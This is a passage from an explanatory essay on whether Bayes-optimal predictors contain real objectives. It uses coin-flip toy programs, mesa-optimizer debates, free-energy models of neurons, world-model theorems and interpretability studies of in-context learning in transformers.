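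The bargaining procedure generated both outcomes, while the weighted sum only rationalizes each one. Taylor noted that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. A prior and a loss inferred from a predictor's reports could be like the weight of 4, which fits the recorded choice but doesn't help predict the next one.

### Three programs with the same reports

Here are three programs that all report 0.625 after heads and 0.375 after tails.

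- The *table* stores the two reports and prints the one that goes with the flip.
- The *formula* stores a prior of 1/2 for the heads-heavy coin. It updates this to a probability $w$ by Bayes' theorem and prints $\tfrac14+\tfrac12w$.
- The *search* calculates $w$ in the same way. It then uses a stored squared-error loss to score every report from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and prints the one with the lowest expected loss.

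Only the search represents an objective. The formula gives the right answer for someone who minimizes squared error, and a programmer may have chosen it for that reason, but no part of its program represents an error. That program does represent a prior, which shows that a program can represent one without also representing a loss.

An engineer can find these differences by editing the code.

| Edit | Table | Formula | Search |
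|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| Change the stored prior to 3/4 | Nothing to edit | 0.700, 0.500 | 0.700, 0.500 |
| Change the stored loss to absolute distance | Nothing to edit | Nothing to edit | 0.750, 0.250 |

Behaviour can sometimes rule out a lookup table. There are over a million possible sequences of 20 flips, so a program that reports correctly on all of them without room for a million entries must use a more compact method. That method could be the formula, which handles any number of flips with one line of arithmetic. Good performance on a huge range of inputs is therefore evidence that a program computes its answers, but not that it runs a search or stores a loss.

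Someone could also turn the search program into the table by running the search once for heads and once for tails, writing down the answers, and discarding the search. The table's reports would be optimal because a search found them, even though the table itself does not search.

### Looking for a score that does some work

The 2019 definition of an optimizer from Hubinger and colleagues requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Anyone who can read the code of a short program can check for both. A trained network has no labelled parts, so the investigator has to decide what would count as representing an objective.

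It is not enough to be able to read the objective off the network's activity. The expected squared error of a report $a$ is

$$w(a-0.75)^2+(1-w)(a-0.25)^2.$$

For any fixed report, the expected loss is a linear function of $w$, so a probe with access to the formula program's memory could recover the expected loss of every possible report, although the program never calculates any of them. To show that a program uses a score to choose its report, the investigator has to change the score and check that the choice changes accordingly.

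#### Whether the objective can be swapped

Another proposed test is whether someone can redirect the system to a different objective. It came up in an online debate about *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which reports that small trained transformers solved regression problems much as gradient descent would, and describes them as mesa-optimizers. Under a forum summary titled *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, davidad called the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice." nostalgebraist replied that it is vacuous to call something an optimizer if it cannot adapt to a change of objective, because any program maximizes a function defined to be highest when the program does what it already does.

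The coin example shows what nostalgebraist had in mind. Let $m$ be the probability of heads on the next flip, and consider a program that starts with a report of 0.5 and repeats the step

$$a\leftarrow a+0.1\,(m-a).$$

After heads, $m$ is 0.625, and the report moves to 0.5125, then to about 0.524, and so on towards 0.625. Each step is exactly a step of gradient descent on squared error. The program takes it using a subtraction that happens to give the slope of this loss. It contains no squared error and no instructions for finding the slope of a function. To make it descend a different loss, a programmer would have to work out a new line by hand and replace the subtraction with it. In nostalgebraist's terms, the transformers implement "gradient descent on squared error" as a single fixed operation, rather than having a general method of gradient descent that they apply to squared error.

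A system can pass the test without having a searchable objective. Suppose a program prints the mean when the user selects squared error from a menu, and the chance of heads for the more likely coin when the user selects absolute error. The user can change which loss the program answers for, but the program never scores a report. A language model that gives different answers when a prompt describes a different loss might work the same way, so the protocol above cannot establish that a model searches by requesting answers for new losses.

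A system that searches can also fail the test. A programmer might write the squared error directly into the search loop, in machine code, leaving no separate loss function to replace. The program would still compare a thousand reports by their expected error. If an attempt to redirect a trained network fails, the investigator may just have edited the wrong place.

There is no sharp boundary between an objective in the mechanism and one in the description. A network might switch between three losses when prompted, or only when an investigator changes one of its parameters, or a thousand of them. At some point it makes more sense to say that the investigator has built a new network, but it is hard to say where.

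#### Whether the optimization happens now or happened earlier

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes systems by when the optimizing takes place. A *direct* optimizer works out the best response to each new problem on the spot, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves and replies. An *amortized* optimizer learns a mapping from problems to answers and then applies the mapping. If $x$ is the observed flip and $y$ is the next one, the two kinds of optimizer solve different problems:

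$$\text{direct: } a(x)=\arg\min_a E\big[(y-a)^2\mid x\big],\qquad \text{amortized: } \hat\phi=\arg\min_\phi E\big[(y-f_\phi(x))^2\big].$$

Here "arg min" means the value that makes the expression smallest. The direct optimizer minimizes over reports every time it receives a flip. In the amortized case, the training process minimizes once, over the network's parameters $\phi$, and afterward the network only calculates $f_{\hat\phi}(x)$. This is called "amortized" because it spreads the heavy computation of training over all the later answers, each of which takes little computation.

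This explains how a predictor can be optimal without optimizing anything. Step 4 of the argument for hidden objectives is that a Bayes rule minimizes expected loss. This is true of an amortized predictor in the sense that its reports have the lowest expected loss, but Step 5 requires the predictor itself to do the minimizing.

Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to behave differently in new situations. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find responses unlike any it has produced before. An amortized optimizer can only generalize from the solutions in its training data, and more computing power mostly brings it closer to the distribution of those solutions. An investigator could look for this difference by giving a system unfamiliar problems and more time to solve them. The result would at most suggest which kind it is, since an amortized optimizer might generalize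 well and a direct one might fail to find new solutions.

Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, uses learned judgements about positions to guide a search through possible moves. Millidge suggests that a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that arises inside an amortized one, because the best way to produce the right answer to some problems is to solve them directly.

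Millidge thought that current architectures made this difficult within a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of steps and no loops. It would be easier across several passes, because a language model's earlier output becomes part of its later input. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are now standard, so the limit on a single pass matters much less than it did. The lack of loops makes a long search within one pass unlikely, but a short one is still possible. In a few steps, a network with enough units could score the eleven reports 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 all at once and pass on the one with the lowest score.

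### Whether a representation shows real beliefs and desires

Philosophers have similarly argued over whether a person whose choices satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem, such as Savage's, really has the probabilities and utilities in the resulting description.

Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same choices also fit descriptions in which the person's degrees of belief are not probabilities. Take someone who gives the heads-heavy coin probability 0.75 after a head, and suppose we measure belief on a scale from 1 to 10, with $b=9p+1$. The person's degrees of belief in the two coins are then 7.75 and 3.25. These don't behave like probabilities, because the coins are exclusive and cover every possibility, but the total is 11 instead of 10, the value for certainty. If the person weights each possible loss by $b-1$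 instead of by $p$, though, every weight is nine times as large, so the best report is still 0.625.

This freedom goes beyond the trade between prior and loss, because it also changes the rule for combining them. If a degree of belief is nothing more than its role in choice, one could fairly object that $b$ is just $p$ in different units. The objection is weaker if degrees of belief are real features of a mind, because then there is a fact about which quantity the mind contains and how the mind uses it, and the theorem does not settle it.

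Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that representation theorems can show what beliefs and utilities are. Real people's choices violate the axioms, so the theorems don't apply to them. Defining "belief" and "utility" as whatever numbers fit the choices creates another problem, because anyone with suitable choices then maximizes expected utility automatically. For a predictor, "it minimizes expected loss" would only restate that its reports fit the pattern, and could not also explain why they do.

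A realist can reply that we should prefer the simplest or most natural description, and that probabilities with expected utility are simpler than Zynda's alternative. This works reasonably well against artificial rescaling, but Mindermann and Armstrong's examples show that preferring simplicity can also lead to descriptions nobody would believe. A better reply is that we have evidence besides choices. People also talk about their beliefs, and neuroscientists can look for quantities in the brain that vary as the description predicts. With such evidence, a realist can accept everything Zynda says about the theorem and still hold that people have degrees of belief.

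Some philosophers hold instead that to have beliefs and desires is just to be well described as having them. On that view, whether the predictor has an objective doesn't depend further on its mechanism. But the table then has the same objective as the search, so knowing that the predictor has an objective gives us no reason to expect anything of it that we wouldn't expect of a table.

Even when a theorem applies, its conclusion can hide how someone decided. A comment on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* describes a person whose choice rule accepts either of two options. Under the theorem, the options count as equally good. But someone who found them impossible to compare and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way. The complete ranking of options therefore comes from how the theorem classifies choices, and the person need not have reached it by deliberating.

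### Coherent behaviour and goals

In AI alignment, the corresponding dispute is about whether coherent behaviour implies goals. According to coherence arguments, a capable agent will avoid strategies that leave it worse off than it needed to be, and will therefore act like a maximizer of expected utility. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) accepts the mathematics but denies that it implies anything about goals. If utility can depend on the whole history of the universe, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a robot that only twitches is coherent, for the same reason that a brick can count as having an objective.

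Defenders of coherence arguments reply that the interesting utility functions concern resources that people care about, such as money or computing time. They argue that developers will train AI systems to use these efficiently because waste is easy to measure. Critics answer that a system can prefer more of a resource to less without going to extremes to maximize it.

Another reply is that the utility functions that fit a twitching robot are all about its immediate surroundings. If a system makes and carries out long-term plans, so that things far away in space and time reliably end up a certain way, it must at least behave as if it were maximizing something about those distant things, which is a much less trivial property. Whether a system has this property still depends on how the observer describes the distant things, since an observer who may use any description can find one under which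 even a drifting rock hits its target. But if the allowed descriptions are reasonably limited, the property distinguishes systems that plan from robots that only twitch.

Neither reply helps step 5 much. Both add an assumption about what the utility function is about, which the complete class theorem leaves open. They also apply to systems that use resources or carry out plans, whereas the coin predictor only outputs a number. Even if a system passed either test, we could attribute only an as-if objective to it until someone had looked at how it makes its plans.

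### A neuron that minimizes free energy

Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston's 2022 paper on canonical neural networks makes the most detailed scientific use of the complete class theorem. They point out that the theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists but does not specify that prior or the rest of the network's implicit model of its surroundings. They find that model for one class of networks.

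A single neuron is enough to show how this works. Let $s$ be $+1$ after heads and $-1$ after tails, and suppose the neuron's activity $x$, a number between 0 and 1, settles at

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=s\ln 3+b.$$

The number $\ln3$ is the strength of the neuron's input connection, and $b$ is a constant that is higher when the neuron's firing threshold is lower. If $b=0$, the activity is 0.75 after heads and 0.25 after tails. These are the probabilities that someone with an even prior would give the heads-heavy coin. If $b=\ln3$, the activity is 0.9 after heads and 0.5 after tails, which matches a prior of 3/4. In general, $b$ equals the logarithm of the prior odds. This is why Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston read firing thresholds as priors. (In their networks, part of each threshold also depends on the strength of the connections, and only the rest counts as a prior.)

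To find what the neuron minimizes, they work backwards from the equation for its activity. The activity changes at a rate proportional to $z-\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Integrating this and reversing the sign gives a cost,

$$C(x)=x\ln x+(1-x)\ln(1-x)-zx,$$

and the activity always moves downhill on it.

*Variational free energy* is a score for beliefs. If $\pi$ is the prior probability of the heads-heavy coin, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the chances of the observed flip for the heads-heavy and tails-heavy coins, then the free energy of believing with probability $x$ that the coin is heads-heavy is

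$$F(x)=x\ln\frac{x}{\pi p_1}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{(1-\pi)p_0}.$$

The free energy $F$ is lowest when $x$ is the probability given by Bayes' theorem. For example, after a head and with an even prior, a belief of 0.75 has a free energy of about 0.693, and a belief of 0.5 has one of about 0.837. If we expand the logarithms, $F$ equals $C$ plus an amount that does not depend on $x$, so when the neuron settles, it also minimizes free energy.

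Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston establish the same match for two-layer networks that learn and act. The networks' connection strengths correspond to beliefs about how hidden causes produce observations and how actions should depend on them. The researchers derive the match by algebra and note that the derivation does not rely on the complete class theorem, which only motivates the project.

#### Where the cost function comes from

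The derivation assumes that a network's activity and the changes in its connections minimize a common cost function. It does not show that real neurons do so. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston offer several reasons for this assumption.

They present the assumption as reflecting physiological knowledge, and it leads to a plausible learning rule in which connections grow stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together. They also argue that such a cost function always exists over a long enough period, and call its existence a "mathematical truism". Activity changes much faster than connections do, so one can add a function that fits recent activity to one that fits the changes in connections before then, and use the sum as the common cost. If the two functions don't match, the network's inference and learning will be biased, so they choose a cost whose two functions match.

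The truism makes the assumption safer but also makes the cost function poor evidence of an objective. For the single neuron, we could have found a cost whatever the equation was, because any smooth rule for changing one number can be written as downhill movement on some curve. The same is true of each neuron in their networks at a given moment, since signals from the other neurons arrive with a delay and so act as fixed inputs. Like the program that repeatedly moves its report a tenth of the way towards $m$, the neuron moves down the slope of a cost function without calculating or storing that function, $C$.

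Their simulations include an objective in a stronger sense, but the researchers wrote it themselves. A network had to cross a maze from left to right within 20,000 steps. After each stretch of movement, it received a risk signal of 0 if it had moved far enough to the right, 0.45 if it had moved a little to the right, and 0.55 if it had not moved right at all. Low risk strengthened the connections behind recent decisions, and risk above 0.5 weakened them. The networks learned to reach the goal. One that began with a stronger built-in preference for moving right did better at first, but later kept choosing to move right even when a wall blocked it.

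Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston then estimated these built-in preferences from the networks' activity and used them to predict how the networks would learn in new mazes. The predictions were good, which shows that priors can be recovered from a mechanism. But when they reconstructed the full cost function, they assumed the form of the risk function was known so, as is common, they recovered a prior after the loss had been supplied.

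#### Tests on living neurons

The theory has done well in experiments on rat neurons grown in a dish. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* reviews early work in which Isomura and colleagues stimulated cultures with mixtures of signals, and some neurons came to respond selectively to one of the underlying sources. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, then compared recorded responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

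*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) reports the most demanding test. The researchers again mixed two hidden sources into the electrical stimuli, and the neurons organized themselves to respond selectively to the sources. Drugs that made the network more or less excitable disrupted this inference, as expected if excitability encodes a prior. Connection strengths changed in a way that reduced free energy, and the theory quantitatively predicted the changes in responses and connections. RIKEN's press release, *Mathematical theory predicts self-organized learning in real neurons* (2023), describes the result as having implications for building animal-like artificial intelligence.

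These predictions could have failed, so the experiments support the model of how neurons respond and learn. They give much less support to the idea that the neurons have an objective. The network's cost and its free energy are the same function, so a neuroscientist who had never heard of free energy could get the same predictions from the equations for thresholds and connections, and no measurement of the neurons could support one description over the other.

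The drug results can also be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a drug raises $b$ from 0 to $\ln3$ in the coin neuron, and we turn the activity $x$ into the report $\tfrac14+\tfrac12x$. The reports rise to 0.70 and 0.50, which fit a prior of 3/4. By the trade between prior and loss, they also fit an even prior with a loss in which errors count three times as much when the coin is heads-heavy. Calling the drug's effect a change of prior is a convention, though a reasonable one for sensory neurons.

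### What good performance does force

Some theorems do let us infer something about a system's internals from its performance. They require the system to do well on many different tasks, and they show that it contains a model of the world.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, one can use its choices to recover an approximate model of how its environment responds to its actions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) extends this to agents that act partly at random, that do well only on average, and that cannot see the full state of their environment.

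Nayebi reduces prediction to bets. Suppose an agent sees one flip and then wins if it correctly bets on the next one. After a head, the best bet is heads, which wins with probability 0.625. The agent's *regret* is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. If $m$ is the distance between the probability of heads and 1/2, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability $q$, its regret is

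$$q\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

With $m=0.125$, this is $0.4q$, so an agent with regret of at most 0.04 makes the worse bet at most one time in ten.

An agent whose memory is in the same state after a head as after a tail has to bet on heads equally often in both cases, although heads is the better bet in one and tails in the other. Its average regret is 0.2 however it bets. Any agent with a lower regret must therefore have a memory that is in different states after a head and after a tail. This conclusion is about the inside of the agent, and it doesn't depend on which description of the agent we prefer.

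How much of the world an agent must model depends on the tasks. Simple bets reveal only which outcome is more likely. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.625 and one that gives it 0.70 will both bet on heads, and Nayebi proves that in general even perfect play in such bets doesn't determine the probabilities. They can be recovered from choices between betting on heads and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. With ten tickets, the chances could be 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If heads has probability 0.625, an agent that always makes the better choice will prefer heads to the six worst tickets. Dividing six by ten gives an estimate of 0.6, and more tickets would give a finer estimate.

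For agents that can see the full state of their environment, long tasks serve the same purpose. Suppose the agent knows it has the heads-heavy coin and must commit, before flipping it 100 times, to "at most $k$ heads" or "more than $k$ heads". The best choice is "more than $k$" for every $k$ from 0 to 74. Nayebi's formula subtracts a half from the number of such choices and divides by the number of flips, which gives $74.5/100=0.745$, close to the true 0.75. With one flip, the agent just needs to know which side is more likely. This is why simple controllers can do well on short tasks without an accurate model.

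The kind of model one can recover is also limited. Suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which turns on a lamp half the time. A hidden coin flip might decide whether both buttons work or neither does, or it might decide which one of the two works. An agent can know exactly how likely each button is to light the lamp and still be unable to say, after one button has lit it, whether the other would have. Nayebi proves that an agent can perform these tasks perfectly without revealing the answer to such counterfactual questions.

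The theorems also don't require the model to be a separate component. An enormous table with the right answer to every bet would have no regret, and Nayebi's formula would recover the same probabilities from it. The agent needs an internal state that differs whenever the right bets clearly differ, and many mechanisms could provide that.

Nayebi comes closest to deriving something like motivation in a result about changing conditions. If an agent's situation shifts between regimes in which opposite bets are best, its memory has to keep track of the regime, and Nayebi compares the functional role of such lasting variables to that of emotions. In the coin example, the regime could be which of the two coins is in use. Keeping track of it gives the agent important information about its circumstances, but doesn't determine what the agent is trying to achieve.

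The goals are an input to these theorems. In Nayebi's setup, the evaluator hands the agent a bet, and the policy is a function of that bet and the agent's memory. To do well, the agent must respond to whichever goal it receives, so it has to register the goal in some form. But the proof doesn't require the agent to have a goal of its own. An agent that simply answers each bet correctly has the same regret as one that does so to serve some further aim, and the formula recovers the same model of the world from both.

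## What has been found inside transformers that infer well

Nayebi's theorems identify what a capable predictor must contain, and this does not include a loss. Trained networks might still contain one, so it is worth checking. Researchers mostly study small networks trained on artificial tasks, chosen so that they can calculate the exact Bayesian answer. They can then compare a network's predictions with that answer and search the network's activity for the quantities that a Bayesian calculation would use.

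A study like this may find that the network's behaviour matches a Bayes rule, or that its internal variables encode a *posterior*, the probability distribution over states given the data. It may also find that the network uses a loss to work out its predictions, as the search program did with squared error. Only a loss used in this way would be a represented objective.

Most of the studies are about *in-context learning*, in which a model gets better at a task by using examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. The coin predictor does a little of this when it responds to the first flip. A transformer can learn much more from a hundred flips, or from a list of points near a line.

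### Two algorithms that agree on one prompt

Suppose each input, or prompt, contains two points $(x,y)$ and a new value of $x$, and the network has to predict the new $y$. The points lie near a line through the origin, with a different slope $w$ in each prompt. If the slopes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in $y$ also has variance 1, then the Bayes rule under squared error is *ridge regression* with a penalty of 1. Ridge regression picks the slope that minimizes the summed squared error plus $w^2$, which is

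$$w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+1}.$$

A cruder method starts with a slope of zero and takes one step of gradient descent on half the summed squared error. With a step size of 1/6, the result is $w=\tfrac16\sum xy$. Ridge regression differs only in that it divides $\sum xy$ by a number that depends on the prompt, rather than always by 6.

| Points in the prompt | $\sum xy$ | $\sum x^2$ | Ridge slope | Slope after one gradient step |
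|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 3) | 8 | 5 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (3, 3) and (3, 6) | 27 | 18 | 1.42 | 4.5 |

Someone who tried only the first prompt could not tell which method a network used, but either of the others would settle it.

Even with more prompts, we can't always tell how a network reached its answer. Suppose we add the penalty to the error and keep taking steps of 1/6. On the second prompt, the slope goes from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and approaches 1. A network that answers 1 might have taken many such steps, or it might have divided 3 by 3. An investigator has to look at what happens between the input and the output to find out which.

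### Whether transformers learn by gradient descent

A transformer passes its input through a series of layers, and the *attention* part of each layer combines information from different positions in the input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* first points out that a simplified attention layer, called linear attention, can take the gradient step above. If the new $x$ is 3, the layer multiplies 3 by each earlier $x$ and its matching $y$, adds the products and divides by 6. For the first prompt, this gives $(6+18)/6=4$, which is what a slope of 4/3 predicts.

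The researchers wrote down parameters that make a layer perform one gradient step, then trained a layer from scratch to see what it would learn. Each prompt had ten points without noise, and each point had ten input values instead of one. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its parameters matched the handwritten ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets worked equally well. Both the trained layer and the gradient step failed on inputs larger than any in training. The last row of the table shows why a fixed step fails there.

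This is unusually strong evidence about what a network computes, but the computation doesn't include a loss. Because the slope starts at zero, the layer needs only products of $x$ and $y$. In the handwritten version with several layers, each layer also replaces every $y$ with the part that the current slope doesn't explain. In the first prompt, the $y$ values 2 and 3 become 2/3 and 1/3. Later layers therefore use errors, but no layer squares and sums them to score a slope.

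Deeper trained networks did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. Their behaviour fit a variant of gradient descent called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. For a network with five linear attention layers, the researchers had to tune two numbers per layer to get a nearly perfect match with GD++. The match was worse for standard attention layers.

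*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that Newton's method is a better comparison than gradient descent, because trained transformers improve with depth much faster than gradient descent does. Newton's method can find the divisor in ridge regression by successive approximation. For the second prompt, it needs the value of 1/3, so it starts with a guess $z$ and repeatedly replaces it with $z(2-3z)$. If the first guess is 1/6, the slopes are 1/2, 3/4, 15/16 and 255/256. Each Newton step squares the remaining error, while each gradient step only halves it. The paper claims only that transformers approximately implement some method of this faster kind. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest.

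Mathematical work from 2026 has both extended and weakened the gradient-descent interpretation. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a result by Ahn and colleagues that the best parameters for a simplified linear transformer perform one gradient step on rescaled inputs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the approach from predicting numbers to classifying examples. But *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives handwritten parameters that let linear attention calculate the least-squares answer directly from its formula. Transformers can therefore solve such problems with or without gradient steps, and a construction doesn't show which method training will find.

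Some of the experimental evidence is less favourable. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a study in which transformers trained for in-context least squares failed once the distribution of prompts changed. Their behaviour followed statistical features of the training data, which suggests memorization. A network that carried out least squares should have coped with the change, but one that took a fixed gradient step would not have, so this result is worse for the least-squares reading than for the gradient-descent one. The paper on logistic regression also mentions a study of adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to cause errors. Attacks on one transformer often failed against classical algorithms, and even against transformers trained from a different random start. Networks with the same accuracy may therefore use different algorithms.

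For language models, the evidence is weaker still. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with gradient descent on the same examples. The two differed in how the order of the examples affected them and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. The gradient-descent explanation has thus held up best where researchers first proposed it, in small and mostly linear networks trained on regression. In those networks, researchers found an algorithm whose results match or approach those of a Bayes rule.

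### Which prior a network learns

As derived earlier, a predictor that minimizes its training loss is a Bayes rule for the mixture of tasks in its training data. Real networks can depart from this systematically.

Suppose engineers train a network on long sequences of flips from the usual two coins, then show it 100 flips of a third coin, 60 of them heads. A Bayesian who believes that only the two training coins exist becomes almost certain that this is the heads-heavy one and gives the next flip a 0.75 probability of heads. A Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally likely gives $61/102$, or about 0.60. The second Bayesian predicts new coins better than the first but the training coins worse.

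*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of two Bayesian predictors a transformer resembles. Each task was a list of eight slopes, one for each input value, and a prompt had up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained the transformer only on those. One Bayesian predictor had a prior limited to the training tasks, and the other had the full normal distribution as its prior, which makes it ridge regression.

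With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first Bayesian and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The transition was clearest when the amount of training data per task increased. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, more data made the network more like the Bayesian limited to the training tasks, as expected. Above a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more data made it more like ridge regression.

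The network's move toward ridge regression is surprising because ridge regression has a higher training loss than the Bayesian estimator that uses the training distribution as its prior. That estimator is optimal on the training tasks. The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means only that the network's prior isn't the training distribution. The network still behaved much like a Bayesian estimator with a broader prior.

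Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had simply stored the training tasks imprecisely. They gave the first Bayesian a blurred prior, which also allowed for tasks close to each training task. The network still did better than this Bayesian on new tasks, even when they chose the best amount of blur. They also trained a smaller network for four times as long, and its threshold did not change.

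Later studies have found similar transitions and offered explanations. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that the shift from memorizing to generalizing is robust across settings. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two thresholds in the number of training tasks. The first depends on speed, since memorizing takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the circuit that generalizes takes about the same time to form regardless. The second probably depends on capacity, because a network can encode and retrieve only so many tasks. A network between the thresholds might therefore still memorize its tasks if training continues, but might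 be unable to once the number of tasks exceeds the second.

The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), researchers drew training tasks from a cap on a sphere and tested on tasks near the opposite side. Networks trained on a narrow cap failed there, but once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, networks trained on it did well over the whole sphere, whatever the number of dimensions.

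These results are an exception to the earlier conclusion that looking for a prior and a loss only recovers what the engineers supplied. The prior that fits a network can differ from its training data, and that difference determines how the network behaves on new tasks. But all the comparisons measure behaviour under squared error, so the exception covers only the prior, and the earlier conclusion still holds for the loss.

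### Whether the predictions are Bayesian

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, studied both the outputs and the internal workings of recurrent networks, an older design that carries a memory forward from one input to the next. Ten of their tasks were prediction problems, such as predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesians on all fourteen tasks.

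The researchers then tested whether the two kinds of system could simulate each other. They trained a translator from the network's memory states to the Bayesian's, and checked whether the translated states gave the right outputs. This worked well. Translating in the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the network's memory contained unnecessary detail. To predict coin flips, for example, a Bayesian needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state. The network may store them differently, since nothing in training penalizes this.

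Mikulik and colleagues found both Bayesian behaviour and internal variables that encode what a posterior depends on. The second finding is less impressive given a control in which the memory states of untrained networks often matched the Bayesian agent's about as well, presumably because a large random network keeps some trace of all its inputs.

Transformers can match a posterior even more closely. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on tasks with far too many possibilities to memorize. In one task, a hidden rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network is shown the pairs one at a time. After 18 pairs, the two remaining outputs each have probability 1/2. The network's uncertainty differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits.

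There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible pairings, but a network can get the exact posterior simply by ruling out the outputs it has already received and dividing the probability equally among the rest. In the second, harder task, a *hidden Markov model* generates symbols as it moves at random between hidden states, and the network has to keep revising its probabilities for the current state. The network's average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A network of the same size without attention had an error of about 0.4 bits at both lengths. A version trained without attention in its last two layers did nearly as well as the full network at the training length, but its error was 1.79 bits on the longer sequences. This suggests that the full network had learned a way of updating that carries over to longer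 sequences. Agarwal and colleagues specify that their claim of exact inference is about the function that the network computes.

Language models are harder to test because nobody knows their prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoid this problem by using a condition that holds for every prior, provided that the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this condition, called the *martingale property*, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of their possible next predictions, weighted by how likely each is. After one head, the coin predictor's probability of heads is 0.625. Another head would raise it to 0.70, and a tail would return it to 0.50. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, these average exactly 0.625. If the probability after two heads were 0.80 instead, the average would be about 0.69,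 and no prior on the coin's bias could explain the predictions.

In three experiments, language models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. That follows if the Bayesian is sure that order is irrelevant, but a Bayesian with other beliefs can violate the property too. Suppose I think that the coins might be swapped between flips, with probability 1/10 each time. After a head, I should give the next flip a 0.60 chance of heads and the one after that only 0.58, so my prediction should drift even though I follow Bayes' theorem. Order matters in much of text, and a language model may treat coin flips as if their order mattered too. The experiments do rule out the simple account that a language model works out a coin's bias as a statistician would.

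### Belief states in a network's activity

For a process with hidden states, the posterior over the current state is called a *belief state*. In the coin example it is a single number, the probability $w$ that the coin is the heads-heavy one. The possible belief states are points on a line, at 0.25 and 0.75 after one flip and at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 after two. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points can form an intricate pattern.

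Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such patterns in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a process called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal. Using linear regression, they found a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activity that matched the belief states and showed the fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

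But a probe that finds belief states may only be finding predictions if the belief state can be calculated from the prediction. This is true of Mess3, just as $w$ can be calculated from the coin predictor's report. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where the pattern starts can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. A network that kept only that prediction would lose the differences between those states.

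Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). The full pattern was spread over several layers and was missing from the last one, which only has to produce the next prediction. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same geometry in recurrent networks and interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

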